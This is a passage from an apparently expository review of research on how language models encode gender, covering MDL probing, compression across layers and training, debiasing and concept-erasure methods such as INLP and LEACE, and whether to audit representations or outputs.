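Across the languages, the probe's F1 score correlated with the gap at −0.65. In languages where gender was easier to extract, Whisper did better for women relative to men. The score was almost unrelated to the error rate for either gender alone (correlations of 0.13 for men and −0.003 for women), perhaps because those rates depend mainly on how well Whisper handles the language.

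This doesn't mean that easier extraction makes the system fairer, because the gap has a sign. A change from +20 to −20 counts as a large decrease even though the inequality is just as great. Showing that performance became more equal would require a correlation with the absolute size of the gap. Attanasio and colleagues also suggest reducing gender extractability to mitigate the gaps, which is odd given their result, because if the correlation were causal, this would make Whisper relatively worse for women.

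Some support for this possibility comes from speech translation, where the system that stored the least gender information usually gave women masculine forms. But 19 languages are a small sample, and they differ in more than gender extractability. Some have few speakers in the data; Yoruba has only 14 men and 20 women. Attanasio and colleagues examined one model on one dataset, and their tests show that the direction of the gap can change between datasets.

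Attanasio and colleagues calculated the correlation using the F1 score of logistic regression probes rather than codelength. They also ran MDL probes, and the two measures followed similar patterns over the course of a recording. They considered the simpler F1 score reliable enough in this case.

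## How gender compression varies across layers, training and debiasing

Orgad and colleagues measured gender compression in one vector per text, the input to their occupation classifier. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured it in every layer of several encoders, models like BERT that read a whole text at once and turn it into vectors. They used the online code and the biographies in Bias in Bios, and repeated each measurement on a network of the same design with random weights.

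### From the first layer to the last

The compression rate fell through the middle layers of both sizes of BERT, of RoBERTa and of JINA Embeddings, a model that search systems use to find relevant documents. The rate then rose steeply shortly before the end of the network and was highest in the last layer. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and a smaller JINA model gave similar results.

The results for the lower layers are less clear. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar write that gender was easy to extract from the first layer of the larger BERT but not of the smaller one, yet they later describe gender information as minimal in the lower layers of all models. They also conclude that larger models store more gender information, but in the last layer the smaller BERT had a slightly higher compression rate than the larger one (23.47 versus 23.08).

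In their interpretation, the early layers set gender information aside in favour of general linguistic features, and the later layers restore and amplify it. An older experiment suggests a simpler explanation. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained the same kind of network on the same text for different tasks, and estimated how well each layer's vector for a word identifies that word. In the network trained to fill in hidden words, as BERT is, the vectors gradually lost this information from layer to layer, then recovered it in the top two. The recovery makes sense because the network has to predict the right word from its last-layer vector. Training also tests it on some visible words, so the last-layer vector for a visible "she" has to identify "she" again.

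Gender compression in biographies could follow the same curve simply because the pronouns do. This is an inference, since Voita and colleagues did not test gender. The explanation fits best if the probe received an average over all the tokens, because the special marker at the start of a text stands for no word and its vector has no pronoun of its own to recover. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar don't specify which vector they used.

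### When gender appears during training

Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tracked gender information during pretraining. They trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch on 508 books, about 26 million words, and saved copies of it along the way. From each copy they took the last-layer vectors of words with a clear gender, such as the Dutch for "king" and "queen", in up to 200 contexts per word. They then trained a linear probe to separate masculine from feminine words and measured its accuracy, rather than codelength, on words it had not been trained on.

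Accuracy was about 50 percent at the start, above 68 percent after two passes through the books, and above 92 percent from about the twentieth pass. It barely rose during the remaining 80 passes. The model's ability to predict hidden words also improved sharply between the sixteenth and twentieth passes, so gender may have become separable as part of a broader improvement in the model's processing of Dutch.

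The information was spread over many entries of the vector. The best single entry out of 768 gave 77 percent accuracy, but a probe without that entry still scored above 92 percent. *The Birth of Bias* (2022), an earlier study of an English LSTM, reports a more concentrated pattern, with the network's input vectors representing gender very locally. The two studies examined different languages, layers and types of network.

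Klein and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that feminine information is stored in fewer entries than masculine information. They trained a separate probe on each entry and found that many of these probes classified most masculine words correctly, while several did so for fewer than 10 percent of feminine words. But a probe that always predicted "masculine" would give the same result even if its entry held no gender information.

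They then applied the full probe to occupations in sentences such as "The woman is a plumber". The gender it predicted for the occupation word matched that of the sentence's subject in 82.5 percent of stereotypical sentences but 43.7 percent of anti-stereotypical ones. For women in stereotypically male jobs, when the job title had no feminine ending, it matched in 9 percent. The vector for "plumber" therefore seems to reflect the usual gender of plumbers more than the gender of the woman in the sentence. A probe trained on occupation words might still detect her gender, because the model could encode it in a different direction from the one that separates "king" from "queen".

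### Why untrained networks score so high

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that, in the layers just before the final rise, gender was easier to extract from the untrained networks than from the trained ones. Orgad and colleagues also found a higher compression rate for an untrained RoBERTa model (5.61) than for one fine-tuned on the original biographies (4.12), although the pretrained model had the highest rate of the three (10.12). Voita and Titov, by contrast, studied mostly grammatical tasks and found that the trained network almost always had the shorter code.

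Pronouns may be the reason. An untrained network's vectors can retain traces of individual words, and training can erase some of them. The labels in Bias in Bios come from the pronouns, so a probe that detected the trace of "she" could predict nearly every label.

This too is an inference, but several results support it. *No Training Required* (2019) finds that untrained sentence encoders do best on tasks that mostly require detecting certain words. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) finds that untrained versions of BERT-like models also rely mostly on word identity, which can mislead researchers who use them as a baseline. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) measured compression for nine properties of sentences. Compression was lower for an untrained BERT than for the pretrained one on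 eight of them, such as verb tense (1.48 against 3.05). The exception was sentence length (3.00 against 2.19), which, like a pronoun, is directly visible in the text.

The Dutch experiment is also consistent with this. At the start of training, the probe did no better than guessing on new words. Random vectors for "king" and "father" have nothing in common, so a probe can learn to recognise both words without being able to classify a third. A probe on biographies doesn't need to classify new words, because the same few pronouns occur in the training and test texts.

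On WinoBias, where Orgad and colleagues hid the pronouns, the untrained RoBERTa had a compression rate of only 0.83. This is weaker evidence that the untrained network relies on gendered words, because the labels were stereotypes and the probe had to classify unfamiliar occupations. A more direct test would delete names, pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies and probe the untrained network again. If it relies on those words, its compression rate should fall close to 1.

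### Bias as compression above the baseline

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar use the untrained network to define bias. In their definition, layer $l$ of a model is biased if

$$C_{\theta}^{\,l} - C_{\text{rand}}^{\,l} > \delta,$$

where $C_{\theta}^{\,l}$ is the layer's gender compression rate, $C_{\text{rand}}^{\,l}$ is the rate for the same layer of an untrained network, and $\delta$ is the smallest difference that counts as significant. They consider a debiasing method effective only if, in every layer, the new rate is no higher than the original model's and at most $\delta$ above the untrained network's.

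If the pronoun explanation is right, the baseline measures how easily a probe can read gender from the words of the text. The untrained RoBERTa's rate of 5.61 means the probe saved 82 percent of the bits. A trained model can therefore encode gender clearly and still count as unbiased. The fine-tuned RoBERTa does so because its rate of 4.12 is below the baseline, even though its predictions were strongly biased.

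Another problem with subtracting compression rates is that equal differences can correspond to very different numbers of bits. On biographies, pretrained RoBERTa exceeded the baseline by 4.51, or 0.08 bits per label. On WinoBias, the version fine-tuned for coreference exceeded it by only 1.15, but this was 0.70 bits per label. With $\delta = 2$, only the biographies result would count as bias, although the difference in bits was nearly nine times as large on WinoBias.

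The baseline is still useful for finding out what training added. Pretraining did make gender easier for a probe to extract from RoBERTa's vectors.

### After fine-tuning

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also fine-tuned RoBERTa and both sizes of BERT to predict occupations. Gender compression fell substantially in all three models, especially in the last layers, where it had been highest. In many cases it fell below the random baseline. The baseline in this experiment was a network trained from random weights on the same occupation task, rather than an untrained network.

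Fine-tuning may actively suppress gender, but a general loss of information could explain the drop in gender compression equally well. When Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the average compression rates of all nine sentence properties fell, though some only slightly. The rate for verb tense fell from 3.05 to 2.38, and the rate for detecting swapped words from 2.41 to 1.61. Nothing in that task penalizes encoding tense. Fine-tuning seems to weaken the encoding of information that the new task doesn't need, and gender may be one example.

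Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also infer that much of the bias in fine-tuned models comes from the output layer. The retraining experiments of Orgad and colleagues partly support this, because the output layer's training data strongly affected how biased the predictions were. But the output layer still gets its gender information from the vectors. At a compression rate of 4.12, a probe needs only 0.24 bits per label, so the vectors contain plenty of gender information for an output layer to use.

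### Debiasing the pretrained model

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested four debiasing methods on models that they had not fine-tuned for a task. Counterfactual data augmentation trains the model on texts with altered gendered words, and dropout switches off more of the network than usual during training. Developers can use either method from the start of pretraining or in extra training afterwards. The other two methods work only after pretraining. ADELE trains small add-on modules on counterfactual texts, and orthogonal projection removes gender-related components from the vectors.

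The table compares compression in the last layer with scores on three benchmarks of stereotyping in a model's word predictions. The ideal score is 50 on CrowS-Pairs and 100 on StereoSet and DiFair.

| Model | Compression rate | Bits per label | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | DiFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, untouched | 23.08 | 0.043 | 55.3 | 64.0 | 58.7 |
| Counterfactual data from the start | 11.98 | 0.083 | 53.8 | 70.6 | 84.3 |
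| Counterfactual data afterwards | 20.34 | 0.049 | 56.9 | 69.1 | 84.6 |
| BERT-base, untouched | 23.47 | 0.043 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| Dropout afterwards | 24.63 | 0.041 | 57.3 | 66.5 | 68.6 |

Training BERT-large on counterfactual data from the start nearly doubled the number of bits per label. Applying the same method afterwards had little effect on compression but improved StereoSet and DiFair scores about as much. Dropout improved all three scores for BERT-base even though gender became slightly easier to extract. A model's outputs can evidently become less stereotyped without much change in how easily a probe finds gender.

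The increase with dropout is only 0.002 bits per label, and the figures have no standard deviations, so it may be due to chance. The change in BERT-large is much larger, but it comes from comparing two separately pretrained models, which may differ in other ways, so it is weak evidence that debiasing has to begin during pretraining.

Even the model with the lowest rate needs only 0.083 bits per label. Some gender information will remain as long as the biographies contain pronouns.

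### When debiasing makes a shortcut easier to find

Debiasing can also make the unwanted information considerably easier to extract. Mendelson and Belinkov found this for shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, the answer tends to be yes when the first sentence contains all the words of the second. A model that relies on this overlap will wrongly conclude that "The judge thanked the clerk" implies "The clerk thanked the judge".

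The debiasing methods they tested use a weak model that learns the shortcut, then discourage the main model from relying on it. One of them, debiased focal loss, trains the main model to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-p_{b,i}\right)^{\gamma}\log p_{m,i},$$

where $p_{b,i}$ and $p_{m,i}$ are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct answer for example $i$. With $\gamma = 2$, an example has a weight of 0.01 if the weak model gives the correct answer a probability of 90 percent, and 0.64 if it gives 20 percent. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

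A linear probe then used BERT's vectors to predict whether a pair of sentences had this overlap. The last column gives each model's accuracy on misleading pairs like the one about the judge.

| Version of BERT | Compression rate | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pretrained | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Fine-tuned, no debiasing | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
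| Debiased, lowest compression | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Debiased, highest compression | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

The debiased models relied less on the shortcut but encoded it more clearly. Mendelson and Belinkov calculated the correlation between the two effects for seven combinations of shortcut and dataset. It was positive in six, between 0.29 and 0.76, but each correlation was calculated from only six to eight models. A further experiment is more convincing because they varied only $\gamma$, which sets the strength of the debiasing. The compression rate rose as they raised $\gamma$ from 1 to 4.

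The increase may be less paradoxical than it seems, because a network can treat overlapping pairs differently only if its vectors distinguish them from other pairs. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that the increase is not necessarily harmful. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) repeats the measurements and finds that compression rose for several shortcuts with every debiasing method except its own, which lowered it.

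In experiments by Orgad and colleagues, oversampling raised the compression rate for gender and scrubbing lowered it. Because the direction depends on the method, results on dataset shortcuts are a poor guide to how a given method will affect gender compression.

### Scores after adversarial scrubbing

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried to remove gender from the vectors rather than delete words from the text. Their method, Adversarial Scrubber, adds a small network (the scrubber) between BERT and the task classifier, and trains the whole system so that an adversary's predictions of gender are as close to 50–50 as possible. They then trained a separate MLP probe on the scrubber's output. The table gives the codelength in bits per label, with the probe's F1 score in brackets.

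| Texts and gender label | Pretrained BERT | Fine-tuned, no adversary | After scrubber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, person described | 0.11 (99.2) | 1.74 (62.3) | 1.74 (57.1) |
| Film subtitles, person spoken about | 0.92 (72.3) | 1.49 (70.2) | 1.78 (40.7) |
| Tweets, author | 1.87 (60.9) | 1.67 (68.6) | 1.96 (48.6) |

On biographies, ordinary fine-tuning for occupation prediction accounts for nearly all of the increase in codelength. The adversary added almost nothing to the codelength and lowered the F1 score. Fine-tuning BERT to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user had the opposite effect, making the author's gender easier to extract.

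Seven of the nine codelengths are above the 1 bit that guessing would require, so they partly reflect the probe's overconfidence. An increase from 1.49 to 1.78 bits therefore doesn't prove that the vectors hold less gender information. The F1 scores are a better guide in these cases. Converting the codelengths into compression rates would not make them comparable with Orgad and colleagues' rates, because the probes and block sizes differ.

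Another reason for caution about the biographies is that the F1 score for occupation was 99.9, while the classifiers of Orgad and colleagues predicted about 86 percent of occupations correctly. The texts may still have contained the opening sentence with the job title. If so, the fine-tuned vectors might have held little except the occupation, and the probe would have had to predict gender from that, which could explain its F1 score of 62.3.

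Codelength is also insensitive when only a faint signal remains. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tests 16 settings of a method that removes gender from vectors representing biographies. Across these settings, the probe's accuracy ranged from 54.0 to 64.1 percent, but codelength varied by only about 2 percent. Some insensitivity is expected, because a probe that predicts with 64 percent confidence and is right 64 percent of the time needs 0.94 bits per label, while one at 54 percent needs 0.995. Stronger removal also reduced accuracy in predicting occupations from 70 to 54 percent.

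### Decoder models

These codelengths and compression rates all come from encoders. Most chatbots use decoders such as Llama, which process text from left to right and predict the next token. Two searches of the preprint literature found no study that measured gender in a decoder with MDL probing, although one may exist.

The pattern across layers may well differ in decoders. Voita and colleagues found that a network trained to predict the next word steadily lost information about the current word across its layers and never recovered it. If gender compression depends on pronouns, it might peak early in a decoder instead of in the last layer. Van Koevering and Field's name probe did best at layer 5 of Llama's 28, which is compatible with an early peak but is weak evidence for one because of how they averaged the tokens.

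Researchers can use MDL probing on an open decoder because the method needs only vectors and labels. They would only have to choose a token at or after the gender cue.

Other research on gender in large language models offers partial evidence. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) finds that the gender information in vectors for first names correlates with real-world statistics. Feminine names often raised the probability that a model would predict a female-dominated job, but it was difficult to detect bias reliably from the vectors. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues examine a model's outputs and representations together and conclude that alignment training reduces bias in the outputs but not in the representations.

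## Whether the model uses the gender a probe finds

A probe and the later layers of a model start from the same vector, but they may use different parts of it. Suppose the first entry of a vector is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the other entries describe the person's work. A probe can predict gender from the first entry with 100 percent accuracy and a high compression rate. But if the output layer of an occupation classifier gives that entry a weight of zero, switching it from 1 to −1 never changes the predicted occupation, so the model stores gender without using it. Neither accuracy nor codelength can show this, because calculating them doesn't involve the output layer.

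### Information that a model stores but doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created this situation on purpose. They trained networks on natural language inference using only pairs of past-tense sentences, so tense could not help a network decide whether one sentence followed from the other. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both versions for tense, and repeated the experiment for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural. The table gives the probe's accuracy for one type of LSTM, where guessing would score 50 percent.

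| Property | Property varied in training | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probe did almost equally well whether or not the property could help with the task. It could not have relied on memorising the relevant words, because its training and test sentences used different ones. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to about 63 percent and again differed little between the two versions.

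In a second experiment, the networks had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" far more often than chance. Networks with smaller vectors retained less information about the "c" but did the task equally well.

### How to test for use

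To find out whether a model uses gender, researchers can remove it from the vectors and see whether the model's answers change. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Find the directions in the vectors that separate women from men.
2. Remove the differences along those directions.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and check that it can only guess.
4. Pass the changed vectors through the rest of the model and compare its answers with the original ones.
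5. Repeat the test with the same number of random directions, to see how much damage any change of that size does.

Pagani and colleagues added a removal test to their MDL probes of the forecasting model because probing alone gives only correlational evidence.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear probe and then remove exactly the part of each vector that the probe uses. For a probe with weights $w$, the new vector is

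$$Ph = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

The weighted sum $w \cdot (Ph)$ is then 0 for every text. In the earlier logistic regression example, with $h = (2, -1)$ and $w = (0.8, 0.5)$, the new vector is about $(1.01, -1.62)$. The probe's sum is now its constant, 0.1, so the probe gives every text the same 0.52 probability of "woman".

A new probe can usually still find gender in another direction, so Ravfogel and colleagues repeat the process until no linear probe beats guessing. They tested this on static word vectors, labelled by whether each word lay closer to "he" or "she". After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100 to 49.3 percent, but an MLP still reached 85.0 percent. Removing ten directions learned from data lowered accuracy to 54.4 percent, while removing ten hand-chosen differences, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered it only to 80.7 percent.

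On the Bias in Bios dataset, using 300 probes to remove gender from BERT's vectors reduced the true-positive-rate gap between men and women from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points, calculated as a root mean square over occupations. Accuracy in predicting occupations fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent.

Gender can remain predictable within each occupation even after it has been removed from the dataset as a whole. Suppose one number in the vector is 1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons. If the four groups are equally large, this number doesn't help to predict gender overall, but it is enough to predict every nurse's gender correctly. Ravfogel and colleagues reduce this problem by training each probe on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation.

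### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) describes a one-step method called least-squares concept erasure. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than constant guessing if and only if the women's vectors and the men's vectors have the same average. The theorem holds for cross-entropy and every other convex loss. With such a loss, a linear classifier's average loss on the women's vectors is at least its loss on their average vector, and the same is true for the men's. If the two averages are equal, the classifier therefore can't do better than making the same guess for every vector.

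LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For two genders, its formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}\; d,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all vectors, $d$ is the women's average minus the men's, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The fraction is a gender score, and the formula subtracts that multiple of $d$. The average scores of women and men differ by exactly 1, so the subtraction closes the gap between their average vectors.

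For example, suppose a vector has two entries, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Women and men differ, on average, only in the first entry. Setting that entry to 0 makes an average squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces it with half of the second entry, which has the same average for both genders, and the average squared change is 0.75.

The direction $d$ is useful even without the adjustment for covariance. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) finds that a single projection based on the difference in averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the similarities between other words less.

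On the biographies, LEACE reduced the gender gap in BERT's true positive rates from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. Refitting the occupation classifier on the changed vectors raised the gap to 15.8 points, undoing almost two thirds of the improvement. This is probably because LEACE equalises the genders' average vectors over the whole dataset but not within each occupation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) emphasises this distinction.

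That paper also points out that a linear score can still help rank people by gender when men and women have the same average score. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, every man scores 0, 90 percent of women score 1, and the other women score −9. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression on this score can't improve on one bit per label, but a cut-off at 0.5 would classify 95 percent of people correctly. Real scores are rarely this lopsided, but it is safer to check both loss and accuracy after removal.

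### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test what BERT relies on when it predicts words. They removed a grammatical property from the last layer's vectors and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before the removal, BERT predicted 94 percent of the words correctly, because they were visible in the text.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
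|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Removing information about parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT seems to use that information. A probe could also detect the start of a phrase well (always giving the more common answer would score 59 percent), but removing that information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much damage removing the property did. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the method removed 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage.

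Elazar and colleagues used a second control to check whether they had removed too much information. They gave the model the correct label for the removed property and retrained its final step. Word accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

Whether a model uses a property can also depend on the input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words BERT had to predict, removing information about phrase ends from its representations lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3 percent. BERT apparently made slight use of phrase boundaries to predict words from context.

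The result also depends on the removal method. *LEACE* repeated the test for parts of speech, one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its greatest effect at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 and had little effect before layer 8, with the largest drop in accuracy at layer 11. INLP's effect at the earlier layers therefore probably came from removing information other than part of speech.

### When removal misleads

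Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) raise the main objection in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. A probe trained to predict gender may also use features that merely correlate with gender, and removing the probe's direction then damages those features. Kumar et al. prove that a probe can use correlated features even when the gender feature alone would give perfect accuracy. Standard training favours a wide margin between the two classes, and using a correlated feature widens that margin if the feature helps to separate the hardest examples.

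The damage can make a fair classifier unfair. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and the second is positive for men and negative for women. An occupation classifier uses only the first, so it ignores gender. Most surgeons in the data are men, so the gender probe puts weight on both numbers, with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. Projection changes the two surgeons' vectors as follows:

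- Male surgeon: $(1, 2)$ becomes $(-0.32, 0.24)$.
- Woman surgeon: $(1, -2)$ becomes $(1.6, -1.2)$.

The classifier now mistakes the man for a nurse but still recognises the woman. A researcher using amnesic probing would see the drop in accuracy and wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on gender.

In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, INLP destroyed more of the useful information as the correlation between the task and the unwanted property grew. Eventually, the classifier did no better than chance.

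LEACE has this problem too. If most surgeons are men, the average vectors for women and men differ partly because of occupation, and LEACE also removes that difference. Estimating the directions on data with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation should help, since occupation then no longer correlates with gender.

The opposite problem is that linear removal leaves nonlinear traces, as the MLP's 85.0 percent shows. A linear output layer might not be able to use these traces, but a language model's middle layers are nonlinear and might be able to. *Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes removal based on a nonlinear probe. *LEACE* expresses doubt that any method can hide a property from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless it is known in detail how the data arose.

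If a model's answers change after gender information is removed from its representations, the cause may be gender or something correlated with it. If they don't change, the model may not use gender, or it may use traces that the removal missed. Comparing tasks that need gender with tasks that don't can narrow this down. In Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' study of retrieval models, removing gender information made the models worse at questions that specified gender but didn't affect their performance on other questions about people. General damage to the representations would probably have affected both, so the models evidently used gender for the first kind of question.

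### Stored and expressed gender on the same prompts

In a study published in March 2026 and revised in May, Bouchouchi and colleagues measured both kinds of bias on the same prompts. The prompts were sentences without gender cues, such as "My friend is a nurse", combining 14 professions with six neutral phrases such as "My friend" or "Someone I know". They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it, and reported mainly on Llama.

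To measure expressed bias, they had the model continue each prompt ten times, which gave 60 continuations per profession. A larger Llama model then labelled the person in each continuation as female, male or neutral. The score for profession $e$ is

$$\text{bias}(e) = \frac{n_F - n_M}{n_F + n_M + n_N},$$

where $n_F$, $n_M$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of female, male and neutral continuations. With 45 female, 5 male and 10 neutral continuations, the score would be 40/60 = 0.67. They then calculated how far the scores differ between professions:

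$$\text{polarisation} = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{e} \frac{|\text{bias}(e) - \mu|}{1+|\mu|},$$

where $\mu$ is the average score. A model that made everyone male would have a polarisation of 0, because it would treat all professions alike.

Bouchouchi and colleagues measured stored bias by estimating a gender direction at each layer from pairs such as "she" and "he", then calculating how far the vector for each prompt's last token lay along that direction. They compared the spread between professions with the spread along 200 random directions, and used topics such as diseases and months as controls.

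Before fine-tuning, the professions whose vectors lay furthest towards "she" were also the ones the model most often made female. This rank correlation was high from the earliest layers but close to zero for the control topics. Bouchouchi and colleagues attribute the weak correlations in earlier studies partly to mismatched prompts and datasets. Their study also differs in comparing professions within one model, whereas the earlier studies compared models. It therefore doesn't show that models with more stored bias produce more biased text.

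They then fine-tuned the models on more than 12,000 examples designed to reduce gender bias. In Llama, the score for "electrician" moved from −0.90 to −0.17. Stored bias fell too, but it stayed above the range for random directions. The paper's title, which says that alignment reduces expressed "but not encoded" bias, is therefore too strong. The order of the professions along the stored gender direction matched the model's original biased output about as well as it had before fine-tuning.

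To test whether the bias could return, they asked the fine-tuned model to describe the person as people would have in the 1950s, "reflecting common gender roles of the time". Finally, they removed the gender direction from every layer as the model wrote. The table gives Llama's polarisation for professions.

| Condition | Gender direction present | Gender direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.44 | 0.08 |
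| After fine-tuning, with the 1950s instruction | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The 1950s instruction brought most of the polarisation back. This is weak evidence of hidden bias, because the instruction is an open request for stereotypes, and a model could follow it using only stored information about the stereotypes of that period. The result does show that fine-tuning left this information available.

The removal results are stronger evidence that the model uses the gender direction when it writes, but they don't prove that the direction carries stereotypes about professions. The direction comes from words such as "she" and "he", so removing it may make the model avoid gendered words altogether. The score counts neutral continuations as unbiased, so this would also lower polarisation. Counting the neutral continuations after removal would help settle the question.

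Fine-tuning reduced polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08 in short reading texts for English learners, but did not reduce it in bedtime stories. The training examples came partly from WinoBias and other short benchmark items, so the model may have learned to avoid stereotypes mainly in texts like those.

### Probing for the answer instead of gender

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, from May 2026, also concludes that gender bias remains in a model's vectors. The researchers tested whether chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering, reduced bias. Each question had a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and an "unknown" option, which was always correct. The probes predicted which of these three types of answer the model had chosen, rather than gender.

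In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was right on 100 percent of about 40 StereoSet test questions without step-by-step reasoning and 84.6 percent with it. Across models, reasoning affected the probes inconsistently. On two other benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B answered "unknown" so often that a probe could score almost perfectly by always predicting that answer, so the researchers excluded those results.

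A high score here shows that the vectors contain the model's choice. This is expected because, according to the appendix, the probe used the vector of the answer token itself, after the model had already chosen. The design also can't reveal a stereotype behind a fair answer, because the probe's correct label in that case is "unknown". That would require a probe that could still predict gender or the stereotype when the model declined to choose. The researchers didn't remove any information from the vectors, so the experiment doesn't show whether what the probes found affects the answers. They also acknowledge that data leakage may have inflated the scores.

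### Whether to audit the vectors or the outputs

The argument for auditing the gender information a model stores is that no output test covers every use of the model. Bouchouchi and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama would have looked much fairer than the original in a test with short prompts, but its stories were as polarised as before. Orgad and colleagues found that retraining an output layer could restore bias. Ravichander and colleagues criticise probing but accept that it can show what information is available when someone reuses a model's vectors for another task, as a company does when it builds a product on someone else's model.

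One argument for judging models by their outputs alone is that outputs are what affect people. Nearly every capable language model stores gender, often for good reasons, so finding it is weak evidence that a particular system is unfair. Removing it may not help. In the retrieval study, the gap between questions about women and men remained after gender was removed, so an audit of the vectors would have pointed to the wrong cause. Outside auditors also often can't access a commercial model's vectors.

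The bedtime stories also support this side, because an output test exposed the problem. Stored bias was well above the random range for both the stories and the reading texts, although fine-tuning had worked for the reading texts. This bias was a reason to test more widely, but it didn't show which task would fail.

For a finished system with one fixed task, thoroughly testing its outputs on realistic cases therefore gives better evidence, and a gender probe adds little. Auditing the vectors is more valuable for a model that other developers will fine-tune or reuse, since nobody can test all of its future outputs in advance. Even then, a low score from one linear probe doesn't rule out a problem, because new classifiers have recovered gender from adversarially trained networks after an earlier classifier failed to detect it.
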